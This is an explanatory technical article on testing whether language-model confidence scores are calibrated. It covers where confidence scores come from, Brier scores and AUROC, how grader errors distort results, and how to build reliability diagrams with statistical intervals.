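# Testing whether a language model's uncertainty matches its errors: calibration error, reliability diagrams and rank correlation

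## Confidence, correctness and the meaning of calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance of rain. The same test applies to a language model when its answers come with a probability of being correct. About 90% of the answers with a probability of 0.9 should be correct.

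A *confidence* is a number from 0 to 1 used as the probability that an answer is correct. Some methods instead give an *uncertainty score*, a number on another scale that only has to be higher when an error is more likely. Testing either one requires a *correctness label* for each answer, which is 1 if a grader accepts the answer and 0 if not.

A language model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, a complication that older classifiers did not have. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at one, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. *On Calibration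 of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern models usually perform better with random sampling than without it, so answers vary in ordinary use too. A model's *success rate* on a question is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. If 20 of 30 sampled answers are correct, the success rate is probably near two thirds, although each single answer is either right or wrong.

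### Where a confidence comes from

Confidence scores commonly come from five sources. The one that needs the least extra computation is the set of token probabilities, which the model already computes as it writes. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a common remedy, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 in this example. Both numbers apply to one particular wording, and a model that is certain of the fact may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

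A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which requires only the text of the reply. However, the percentage is itself generated text and depends on how the user words the request. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that models tend to give high, round figures.

The third method asks the model whether its own answer is true or false. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and its proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They measured the probability that the model assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True). This uses the model's next-token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write a percentage. The method worked better on short-answer tasks when the prompt also listed five answers that the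 model had sampled for the same question.

Another way to get a confidence is to sample several answers and measure how often they agree. If seven of ten sampled answers are the same, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. This method misses consistent mistakes, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a confidence of 1. Counting identical strings also treats paraphrases as disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether two answers each imply the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten used different wording, the entropy of the raw strings would be 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. Entropy is an uncertainty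 score rather than a probability, so it has to be converted into a confidence before a calibration test can use it.

The last source is a probe, a small model, often linear, that predicts some quantity from a language model's hidden activations. These are the long lists of numbers that the language model's layers compute as it processes text. To build a probe that predicts correctness, a researcher collects questions, samples and grades the model's answers, and fits the probe to the grades. The probe can then produce a score before the model has written any of its answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained something similar, an extra output that estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers per question to make its training labels. This output is not a probe in the strict sense because they adjusted the whole language model along with it, and training a probe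 does not change the language model.

The choice among these sources often depends on access to the model and the computation required. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) notes that many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text. In that case, only the stated percentage and agreement among samples are available. Measuring agreement among ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one answer. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals and a supply of graded answers.

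### Calibration

Write c for the confidence in an answer and Y for its correctness label. The confidence is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the confidence takes.

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all answers with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. The model is overconfident at that level if only 60 are right and underconfident if 95 are. Because the test is finite, the number correct would typically differ from 80 by about four, even if the model were perfectly calibrated and its answers independent.

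Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer cannot show that a confidence of 0.8 was wrong, because a calibrated model gets one in five of the answers at that confidence wrong. A model can also be calibrated while being bad at its task. For example, a model that answers 20% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated.

Calibration also depends on which questions are in the group. Suppose that the 100 answers at 0.8 consist of 50 about history, of which 48 are correct, and 50 about arithmetic, of which 32 are correct. In total, 80 are correct, which matches the stated confidence. Yet the model's accuracy is 96% on history and 64% on arithmetic, so it is overconfident for someone who uses it only for arithmetic. The same difficulty appears in forecasting theory. Dawid observed in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that good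 calibration over all days does not guarantee good calibration on every subset of days that a critic might pick in advance.

### Discrimination

A model that gets 70% of its answers right is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, because 70% of the answers at that confidence are correct. But the confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Dawid made the same point about a weather forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain.

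A constant predictor, which gives every answer the same confidence, lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. One measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant predictor scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

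*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes forecasting as two tasks, sorting cases into groups and assigning a probability to each group. Discrimination depends on the sorting and calibration on the probabilities, so a predictor can do well at one and badly at the other. The table shows three invented predictors on the same 100 answers, 70 of which are correct.

| Predictor | Confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
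|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7 for all 100 answers | Yes | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Two groups | 0.9 for 60 answers (54 correct), 0.4 for 40 answers (16 correct) | Yes | 0.79 | 0.150 |
| Perfect ranking, wrong labels | 0.6 for the 70 correct answers, 0.5 for the 30 wrong ones | No | 1.00 | 0.187 |

The predictor in the last row separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it assigns a confidence of 0.6 to answers that are always correct and 0.5 to answers that are always wrong. This fault is easier to repair than the constant predictor's. With enough graded answers, we could make the predictor perfect by changing 0.6 to 1 and 0.5 to 0. Relabelling can't help the constant predictor, because it assigns every answer the same confidence.

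### The Brier score

The last column of the table combines the two properties in one number. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome over n answers:

BS = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 means complete confidence in every correct answer and none in any wrong one. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Meteorologists had noticed that a scoring system could tempt a forecaster to "play the system" by forecasting something other than what he expected, and Brier wanted a score that avoided this.

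A short calculation shows why this one works. Suppose that the true probability of a correct answer is q, and that the predictor gives confidence c. With probability q the answer is correct and the penalty is (1 − c)²; otherwise the penalty is c². The expected penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on c, and the other term is smallest, at zero, when c = q. The expected penalty is therefore lowest only when the model reports the true probability. For q = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model reports 0.7, 0.25 if it is underconfident and reports 0.5, and 0.30 if it is overconfident and reports 1.

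Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, without the square, the score would lose this property and reward exaggeration. When the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 would give an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 would give only 0.30. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) warns against such intuitively appealing but improper rules.

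Brier's original formula summed the squared differences over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern values. In his example, rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster without skill who gave 0.3 every time would score 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale. More importantly, Brier scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, because the term q(1 − q) depends on the questions. A model can easily get a low score on a set of questions that it nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong.

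### From rain forecasts to language models

Brier's paper also contained an early version of the comparison used in calibration tests today. He grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and compared each group's probability with how often it rained. The two were related, but he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began including probabilities of rain in its public forecasts, which created long records for such comparisons. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that American forecasters could produce reliable probabilities. By then, Murphy had split the Brier score into three parts, which measure calibration, discrimination and the variability of the outcomes.

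Machine learning adopted both these ideas and their vocabulary. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two classes. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this was no longer true of modern networks. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a modern 110-layer network was more accurate but considerably overconfident. They did not claim to know the cause, but they found that miscalibration grew with the network's depth and width. One mechanism they suggest is that once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. Accuracy can therefore improve without calibration improving, which is a reason to test the two separately.

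In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues applied these tests to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using both multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers. More recent work, such as the survey by Lin and colleagues, extends the tests to agents, where a language model carries out a task over many steps and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones.

### What a tested confidence is good for

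The most direct use of a confidence score is to decide when a model should abstain or pass a question to a person or a stronger model. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that hands control to doctors when its confidence is low. Calibration makes it possible to calculate the threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and a review by an expert, who is always right, costs $10. If the model is calibrated, using an answer with confidence c costs (1 − c) × $100 on average, so review is cheaper when c is below 0.9. But suppose the model gives 0.95 confidence to answers that are correct only 80% of the time. The rule accepts them all, at an average cost of $20 each, twice the cost of a review.

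Discrimination matters more when the amount of checking is fixed. A reviewer who has time for 100 of 1,000 answers only needs to know which to read first. If 300 of the answers are wrong and every answer has a confidence of 0.7, the reviewer can only choose at random and will find about 30 errors. With the two-group predictor from the table, the reviewer would read the answers with a confidence of 0.4 and find about 60. Yang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to computing time, which a provider can devote to the questions where further attempts are most likely to help.

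Both uses become more important as answers become harder to check. Grading a trivia answer takes seconds, but checking a long program or a scientific analysis may take an expert days, so nobody can check every one. Overseers can grade a sample, compare the model's confidence with the grades, and then use that confidence to decide which of the remaining answers to check. This works only to the extent that the sample resembles the rest. When Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) predictor only on trivia questions, it was often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task. Overseers also have to consider the stakes, because the same probability of error can justify a check in one case and not in another. Lin and colleagues point out that opening the wrong file is easy to undo, while sending an email to the wrong person may not be.

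## Deciding what the confidence should predict and who judges correctness

A confidence of 0.6 can mean the probability that a particular answer, already written, is correct, or the probability that the model will get the question right when it tries, which is its success rate. The two can differ because a language model samples its answers, so anyone testing a confidence has to choose one and collect the labels that go with it.

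### One answer or the success rate

Yang and colleagues call the two targets *response calibration* and *capability calibration*. In response calibration, the confidence s(x, y) may depend on both the question x and the answer y, and calibration is defined in the usual way, with the answer's correctness C(x, y) as the label.

Capability calibration compares a confidence s(x) with the success rate, which is

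μ(x) = P(C(x, y) = 1), where the model samples y in response to x.

The confidence is perfect if s(x) = μ(x) for every question. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which a constant predictor can satisfy even if it is far off on every question.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 6 times in 10 and has just given a wrong answer. The label for response calibration is 0, while the target for capability calibration is still 0.6. The table compares two invented predictors on this question by their mean squared error over many sampled answers.

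| Predictor | Confidence | Error against each answer's label | Error against the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the question | 0.6 every time | 0.240 | 0 |
| Reads the answer too | 0.95 for correct answers, 0.10 for wrong ones | 0.006 | 0.174 |

Each predictor is good at one task and poor at the other. The 0.240 in the first row is μ(1 − μ), the part of the expected Brier score that does not depend on the confidence. Yang and colleagues prove that, for predictors that see only the question, the Brier score against success rates equals the expected Brier score against single answers minus the average of this term.

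A user deciding whether to accept an answer needs response calibration, because the other answers the model might have given don't matter. But a system that routes questions to either a cheap model or an expensive one must estimate, before either model writes anything, how likely the cheap one is to succeed. Confidence in the cheap model's answer would come too late, because the system would already have spent the time and money to produce it.

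The success rate also helps in planning repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, the model needs 1/μ of them on average to get a correct answer, about 1.7 in the example. The probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, which is 0.94 for three attempts. After k attempts, one more adds μ(1 − μ)ᵏ to this probability. A second attempt at the example question therefore adds 0.24, while a first attempt at a question with a success rate of 0.3 adds 0.3, so a system with one attempt left should use it on the untried question. These calculations assume that something, such as a set of software tests, can recognise the correct answer among the attempts.

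Response calibration needs only one graded answer per question, but estimating a success rate takes many because a few answers give a noisy estimate. The success rate also depends on the model, prompt and sampling temperature, so the target can change even when the questions stay the same.

### The unit to judge

The simplest unit to score is a short answer that is either right or wrong. Researchers can score longer responses the same way if each ends in an answer that is easy to check. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice and arithmetic questions for this reason. The label then applies only to the final choice or number, so a response can be marked correct despite a mistake in its reasoning.

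A biography or an image description has no final answer to check, so graders usually split it into separate claims. *IntroConformal* (2026) does this for image descriptions. Suppose a text makes 20 claims and 18 are true. A confidence of 0.9 is right for each claim but too high for the whole text being free of errors. If each claim independently had a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all 20 were true would be only about 0.12. Averaging over claims also gives long texts more weight, since a text with 40 claims counts as much as eight texts with five claims each.

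For an agent, the outcome that matters is usually whether the whole run succeeded. Lin and colleagues show that calibrated confidence in each step does not give a calibrated confidence in the run. In a large set of ten-step runs, for example, every step might have a confidence of 0.9 and be correct 90% of the time. The share of runs with no mistakes is then 35% if the errors are independent, 90% if they all fall in the same tenth of the runs, and zero if every run has exactly one. The steps are perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so the tester has to compare a confidence in the run with the outcomes of whole runs. A confidence reported only at the end may also come after the agent has done something irreversible, so Lin and colleagues test confidence at checkpoints during the run.

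### Refusals, unfinished answers and multiple valid answers

A model that refuses to answer may still report a confidence, but what the number refers to is often unclear. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), the prompt told models to report 0 if they had given no factual answer. Across fourteen models, the share of refusals with a confidence of exactly 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6%, with a median of 35.6%. When they didn't follow the instruction, eleven models mostly reported 1. Two others mostly reported values such as 0.95, which plausibly expressed confidence in the decision to refuse. The study therefore calculates calibration only on real answers.

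Whether refused questions are counted can change the result considerably. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 720 right. It refuses the other 200, but if forced to answer them, it would give a confidence of 0.4 and get 40 right.

| Treatment of the 200 refusals | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% | 0.90 | 0.090 |
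| Count them as wrong, with confidence 0 | 72% | 0.72 | 0.072 |
| Count them as wrong, with confidence 1 | 72% | 0.92 | 0.272 |
| Force an answer | 76% | 0.80 | 0.112 |

Leaving refusals out makes this model look perfectly calibrated, because it removes the questions on which the model would have been overconfident. Real refusals are similarly selective. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did. The model abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. A test on the remaining answers would contain relatively few low-confidence cases. Because each model refuses different questions, a fair comparison between models should also include results on the questions they all answered.

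Error rates need a stated denominator too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the probability of releasing a wrong answer from the error rate among released answers. The model in the table releases 80 wrong answers, which is 8% of all questions but 10% of the 800 it answers. If it refused half of those 800 at random, the first figure would fall to 4% and the second would stay at 10%.

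Refusals can be marked correct or incorrect when the test includes questions that a model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2025) asks models to answer from a supplied text, or to refuse if the text is inadequate, and calculates calibration separately for answers and refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) instead treats any response without a readable choice from A to D as a refusal and scores it at 25% confidence, the level of a random guess. Most of its refusals came from one type of question, which asked models to look up words in a text. Many of the models that refused were avoiding copyrighted material, so their copyright policy affected their calibration scores.

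Evaluators also have to decide how to treat a response that a length limit cuts off before the model gives its result. Marking it wrong measures how the model performs under that limit. Leaving it out can make the model look better than it is, since hard questions often produce the longest attempts. Running the affected questions again with a higher limit would show how much the limit changes the results.

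Restricting the output to valid choices avoids unreadable answers, but it can hide uncertainty. Suppose a model gives the options A to D a total probability of only 10%, including 6% for A. Rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1 gives A a confidence of 60%. Müller and colleagues warn that such a number reflects the model's preference among the options and may conceal its doubt about all of them.

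Questions with several valid answers can distort both the confidence and the correctness label. If a model is asked ten times for a prime number between 10 and 20, it might answer 11 four times, 13 three times, 17 twice and 19 once. Agreement among the samples gives a confidence of only 0.4 in the most common answer, although every answer is correct. A grader whose answer key lists only 13 would put the success rate at 0.3 instead of 1. Removing such questions is reasonable if the tester chooses which to remove before seeing how well the confidence predicts correctness.

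### Who decides what is correct

The strictest automatic grader is *exact match*, which marks an answer correct only if it is identical to the dataset's reference answer. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but rejects "The capital of France is Paris" if the reference is "Paris". Text-overlap measures give partial credit for shared words. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Recall is the share of the reference that this sequence covers, and precision is the share of the answer that it covers. The F1 version combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

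In the Paris example, recall is 1 and precision is 1/6, so F1 is 0.29. The answer would count as correct with a threshold of 0.1 but wrong with a threshold of 0.5. Using recall instead avoids this penalty for length, but "Lyon, Marseille or Paris" would also get full recall.

A language model can also judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic graders with people on 450 answers, each with four human labels. Model judges agreed with people most. Several common overlap measures agreed poorly, and the best threshold for accepting an answer varied by task.

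Human labels can also be wrong. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to ignore their own knowledge and compare each answer only with the reference, so a mistake in the reference would carry over into the labels. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports obvious labelling problems in most of the 15 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA on which its model judges disagreed most. One question asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". Another asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at".

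### How the grader changes the ranking of methods

The paper by Ielanskyi and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) found that on common question-answering datasets, overlap measures often disagreed with model judges and with one another, and the ranking of uncertainty methods changed with the grader. Part of the disagreement came from widely used implementations of two overlap measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which return zero if either text has fewer than two or four words, respectively. Most of the reference answers had only one or two words, so even a perfect answer could score zero.

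To see how far a researcher could exploit this, they chose the most favourable grader for each of 14 methods and counted how often the method finished in the top three. Compared with using the average over several model judges, this raised the top-three rate of a method based on the least likely token in the answer from 12.5% to 50%. The rate for perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, rose from 12.5% to 44.4%. Using the length of the answer as the uncertainty score went from 31.2% to 56.2%.

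The study's main remedy is to grade the answers with several combinations of judge model and prompt, calculate the AUROC with each set of labels, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for the study cost about $40. Averaging makes the result depend less on the choice of judge, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the judges share, such as one caused by a faulty reference answer.

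They also recommend tasks that a program can check exactly, such as writing code that must pass tests or text that must satisfy stated constraints. These tasks remove the need for an uncertain judge, but a method that does well on code may not do well on trivia, and no method was best on every kind of task.

### When the grader and the uncertainty score share a bias

Answer length is a particular problem because it can affect both the grader and the uncertainty score. An uncertainty score based on the probability of the whole answer is higher for long answers, and ROUGE-L F1 penalises them too. When a correct answer is wordy, the uncertainty score is high and the grader wrongly marks the answer as an error. The test then credits the uncertainty score with predicting an error that the model didn't make.

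Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight uncertainty methods, seven graders, four models and four datasets. Scores based only on answer length were competitive under the overlap graders but came last under the model judges. Length bias can also make a method look worse than it is. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found that uncertainty measured by perplexity or average token entropy fell as answers got longer, so a grader that penalises length would put these methods at a disadvantage.

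Answer length can be linked to correctness even when the grading is accurate. Hard mathematics problems, for example, may need longer solutions and also produce more mistakes, in which case length is a valid predictor of error. To check whether grading errors cause the link, a tester can compare the grader's judgments with human labels separately for short and long answers.

Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method, since its mistakes in the two roles may coincide. Probes carry a related risk because they are trained on a grader's labels. If the same grader marks the test answers, a probe can score well by learning which answers that grader accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

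### How grading errors flatten the results

Even a grader whose mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence distorts a calibration test. Suppose that it marks 10% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. Take 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9 from a perfectly calibrated model. Of the 900 right answers, the grader accepts 810, and it also accepts 5 of the 100 wrong ones. The apparent accuracy is 81.5%. At a confidence of 0.1, the grader accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, which gives 13.5%. In general,

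apparent accuracy = 0.05 + 0.85 × true accuracy.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 70% | 64.5% |
| 90% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 90% |

With these grading errors, a calibrated model's plot of measured accuracy against confidence rises from 5% to 90% instead of from 0 to 100%. The model looks overconfident when its confidence is above one third and underconfident when it is below. Grading errors can also hide real underconfidence, since a model that reports 81.5% confidence for answers that are right 90% of the time would look perfectly calibrated.

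Testing more answers does not correct for grading errors. With 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9, the apparent accuracy would typically fall within about four percentage points of 81.5%. With 10,000, it would typically fall within 0.4 points of the same incorrect figure. Sampling more answers to each question does not help either. If the answer key is wrong, the grader may reject every correct answer to a question, and the measured success rate on that question will stay near zero however many answers the tester samples.

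Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive the same straight-line relation for any fixed pair of error rates. They show that averaging several graders' labels or taking a majority vote does not generally remove the bias. They also warn that adjusting a model's confidence to fit faulty labels can worsen its true calibration. In the example, this adjustment would replace a correct confidence of 0.9 with 0.815.

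Grading errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5 as well. Let a be the share of accepted answers that are truly right, and b the share of rejected answers that are truly wrong. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the confidence, the analysis by Santilli and colleagues reduces to

apparent AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1).

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 and the grader mislabels 10% of all answers at random. If half the answers are right, the apparent AUROC is 0.74. If 90% are right, it drops to 0.65, because half of the answers the grader marks wrong are correct. The same grading error rate therefore lowers the AUROC more when the model being tested is more accurate. With enough data, such errors don't change the order of the uncertainty methods on a given set of answers, but they make comparisons between models misleading.

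### Correcting for the grader

If the error rates are known, a tester can reverse the calculation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 for estimating prevalence with an imperfect test:

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, here 0.90, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 0.95. The correction changes an apparent accuracy of 81.5% to 0.765 / 0.85, or 90%. Hanada and Futami apply the same correction to single labels, so that the labels' average within any range of confidence is right. Here, an accepted answer counts as 1.12 instead of 1, and a rejected one as −0.06 instead of 0.

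The grader's error rates usually come from a sample of answers that both people and the grader have marked. Lee and colleagues give an example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If it accepts 30% of a very large test set, about 200 human labels are enough to narrow the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy to less than 10 percentage points. Hanada and Futami show how to estimate the error rates without true labels, using several graders whose errors are independent given the true label. That assumption is doubtful for model graders that read the same faulty reference.

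Dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1 magnifies any remaining error in these rates. With a divisor of 0.85, a 2-point error in the numerator becomes 2.4 points, but with a divisor of 0.2 it becomes 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using one pair of error rates for every model can bias comparisons, because a judge may make different mistakes on different models' answers.

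The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same at every level of confidence. A shared length bias breaks this assumption, because the long answers that the grader wrongly rejects also have low confidence. The tester can instead estimate the error rates separately for low-, medium- and high-confidence answers. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the tester then needs to know only the average label noise in each range, not which labels are wrong. The tester still needs human labels in every range, including labels for wrong answers with high confidence, which may be rare in a random sample.

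Random grading errors can make a system too cautious. When *IntroConformal* flipped 15% of the claim labels used to set its acceptance threshold, the threshold rose and the abstention rate went from 25% to 77%. The measured risk of error fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but the system became much less useful. The paper warns that a systematic bias could instead make the threshold too permissive, for example if a grader tends to accept fluent but false claims.

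## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, using answers that each have a confidence and a correctness label. A calibrated model's points lie on or near the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence, and points far from it show the confidence levels at which the two differ. Błasiok and Nakkiran (*Smooth ECE*, 2024) trace the diagram to tables that meteorologists were making by 1920.

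### The procedure

1. Collect a confidence and a correctness label for each answer to a set of held-out questions. These are questions that nobody used to train the probe, choose the prompt or adjust the confidence.
2. Sort the pairs by confidence and divide them into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. Decide in advance which bin gets a confidence that falls exactly on an edge.
3. Calculate the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin.
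4. Plot one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, and add the diagonal.
5. Print the number of answers beside each point and draw an interval around its accuracy.
6. Put a histogram of the confidences under the plot.

The table applies this to 1,000 invented answers, all with a confidence of at least 0.5. Its last two columns allow for chance in two ways, explained below.

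| Mean confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval for the accuracy | 95% range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 144 | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

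All five points lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident. The gap is 5 percentage points in the two lowest bins, 13 at a confidence of 0.85 and 10 at 0.95. In the histogram, the top bin has 40% of the answers, which matters when deciding which gap to fix.

Some diagrams plot accuracy against the midpoint of each bin instead of its mean confidence, which can hide miscalibration. Suppose nearly every answer in the bin from 0.9 to 1 has a confidence of 0.99, and 95% of the answers in that bin are correct. Using the midpoint, 0.95, puts the point exactly on the diagonal, although the model is overconfident by about four percentage points.

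### Choosing the bins

The bins in the table have equal width, but bins can instead hold equal numbers of answers. With five bins of 200, the two lowest rows merge into one point with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55, and the top row splits in two. The lower half of that row might have a mean confidence of 0.92 and 168 correct answers, and the upper half 0.98 and 172. Accuracy would then rise only from 84% to 86%, while the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow from 8 points to 12.

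Bins of equal width hide differences in accuracy where answers are crowded together, which for language models is usually at high confidence. They also leave some points based on very few answers. Bins of equal count avoid the second problem, but they hide detail where answers are sparse. If 1,000 answers were split into five bins of equal count and only 30 had a confidence below 0.3, those 30 would share a bin with 170 more confident answers, and the diagram could not show whether the confidences below 0.3 matched the model's accuracy.

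The choice between equal-width and equal-count bins can change the result considerably. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked language models to state their confidence and binned the same answers both ways. For LLaMA-4-Maverick on the multiple-choice test MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.115 with equal-width bins and 0.078 with equal-count bins.

The number of bins also matters, especially in a small test. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over a three-month season. The same forecasts produced drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. They found that putting an equal number of forecasts in each bin did not remove the instability, mainly because many forecasts can share a value at the edge of a bin. If all 400 answers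 in the top row had a confidence of exactly 0.95, there would be no way to split them into two bins of 200 by confidence. A program might split them by their order in the file, and if the file lists history questions before arithmetic, the diagram would show two different accuracies for the same confidence.

Any bin can also hide errors that cancel out. The 200 answers around 0.75 might be 100 at a confidence of 0.72, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 0.78, of which only 50 are correct. The model is underconfident about the first group and badly overconfident about the second, but the single point at 0.65 looks like moderate overconfidence. A simple precaution is to draw the diagram with several numbers of bins and both binning methods, and to trust only the features that appear in every version.

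### How far chance can move a point

The accuracy in a bin is an estimate from a limited number of answers. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of true accuracies that are compatible with it. For an observed accuracy p among n answers, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the top row of the example, p = 0.85 and n = 400 give 0.81 to 0.88. The more familiar formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), fails in just the bins where a confident model's answers tend to fall. If all ten answers in a bin are correct, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

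A *consistency band* shows how much the points would vary by chance if the model were calibrated. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*, introduced a way to calculate one by simulation, which works with any choice of bins. The tester draws a new set of confidences at random from the real ones, with replacement. Each drawn confidence represents a simulated answer, which is marked correct with a probability equal to that confidence, so the simulated model is calibrated by construction. The tester bins these answers, calculates the accuracy in each bin, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The band covers the middle 95% of the simulated accuracies in each bin.

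The last column of the table shows the approximate results. A calibrated model would usually get between 93% and 97% of the answers in the top bin right, so an accuracy of 85% is strong evidence of overconfidence. The points at 0.75 and 0.85 also lie outside their ranges. The two lowest points are inside theirs, so the apparent overconfidence there could be due to chance.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan distinguish consistency bands, which surround the diagonal and test whether the results are consistent with a calibrated model, from confidence intervals, which surround the observed accuracy and show how large the miscalibration might be. In the top bin, for example, the true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably between 7 and 14 percentage points.

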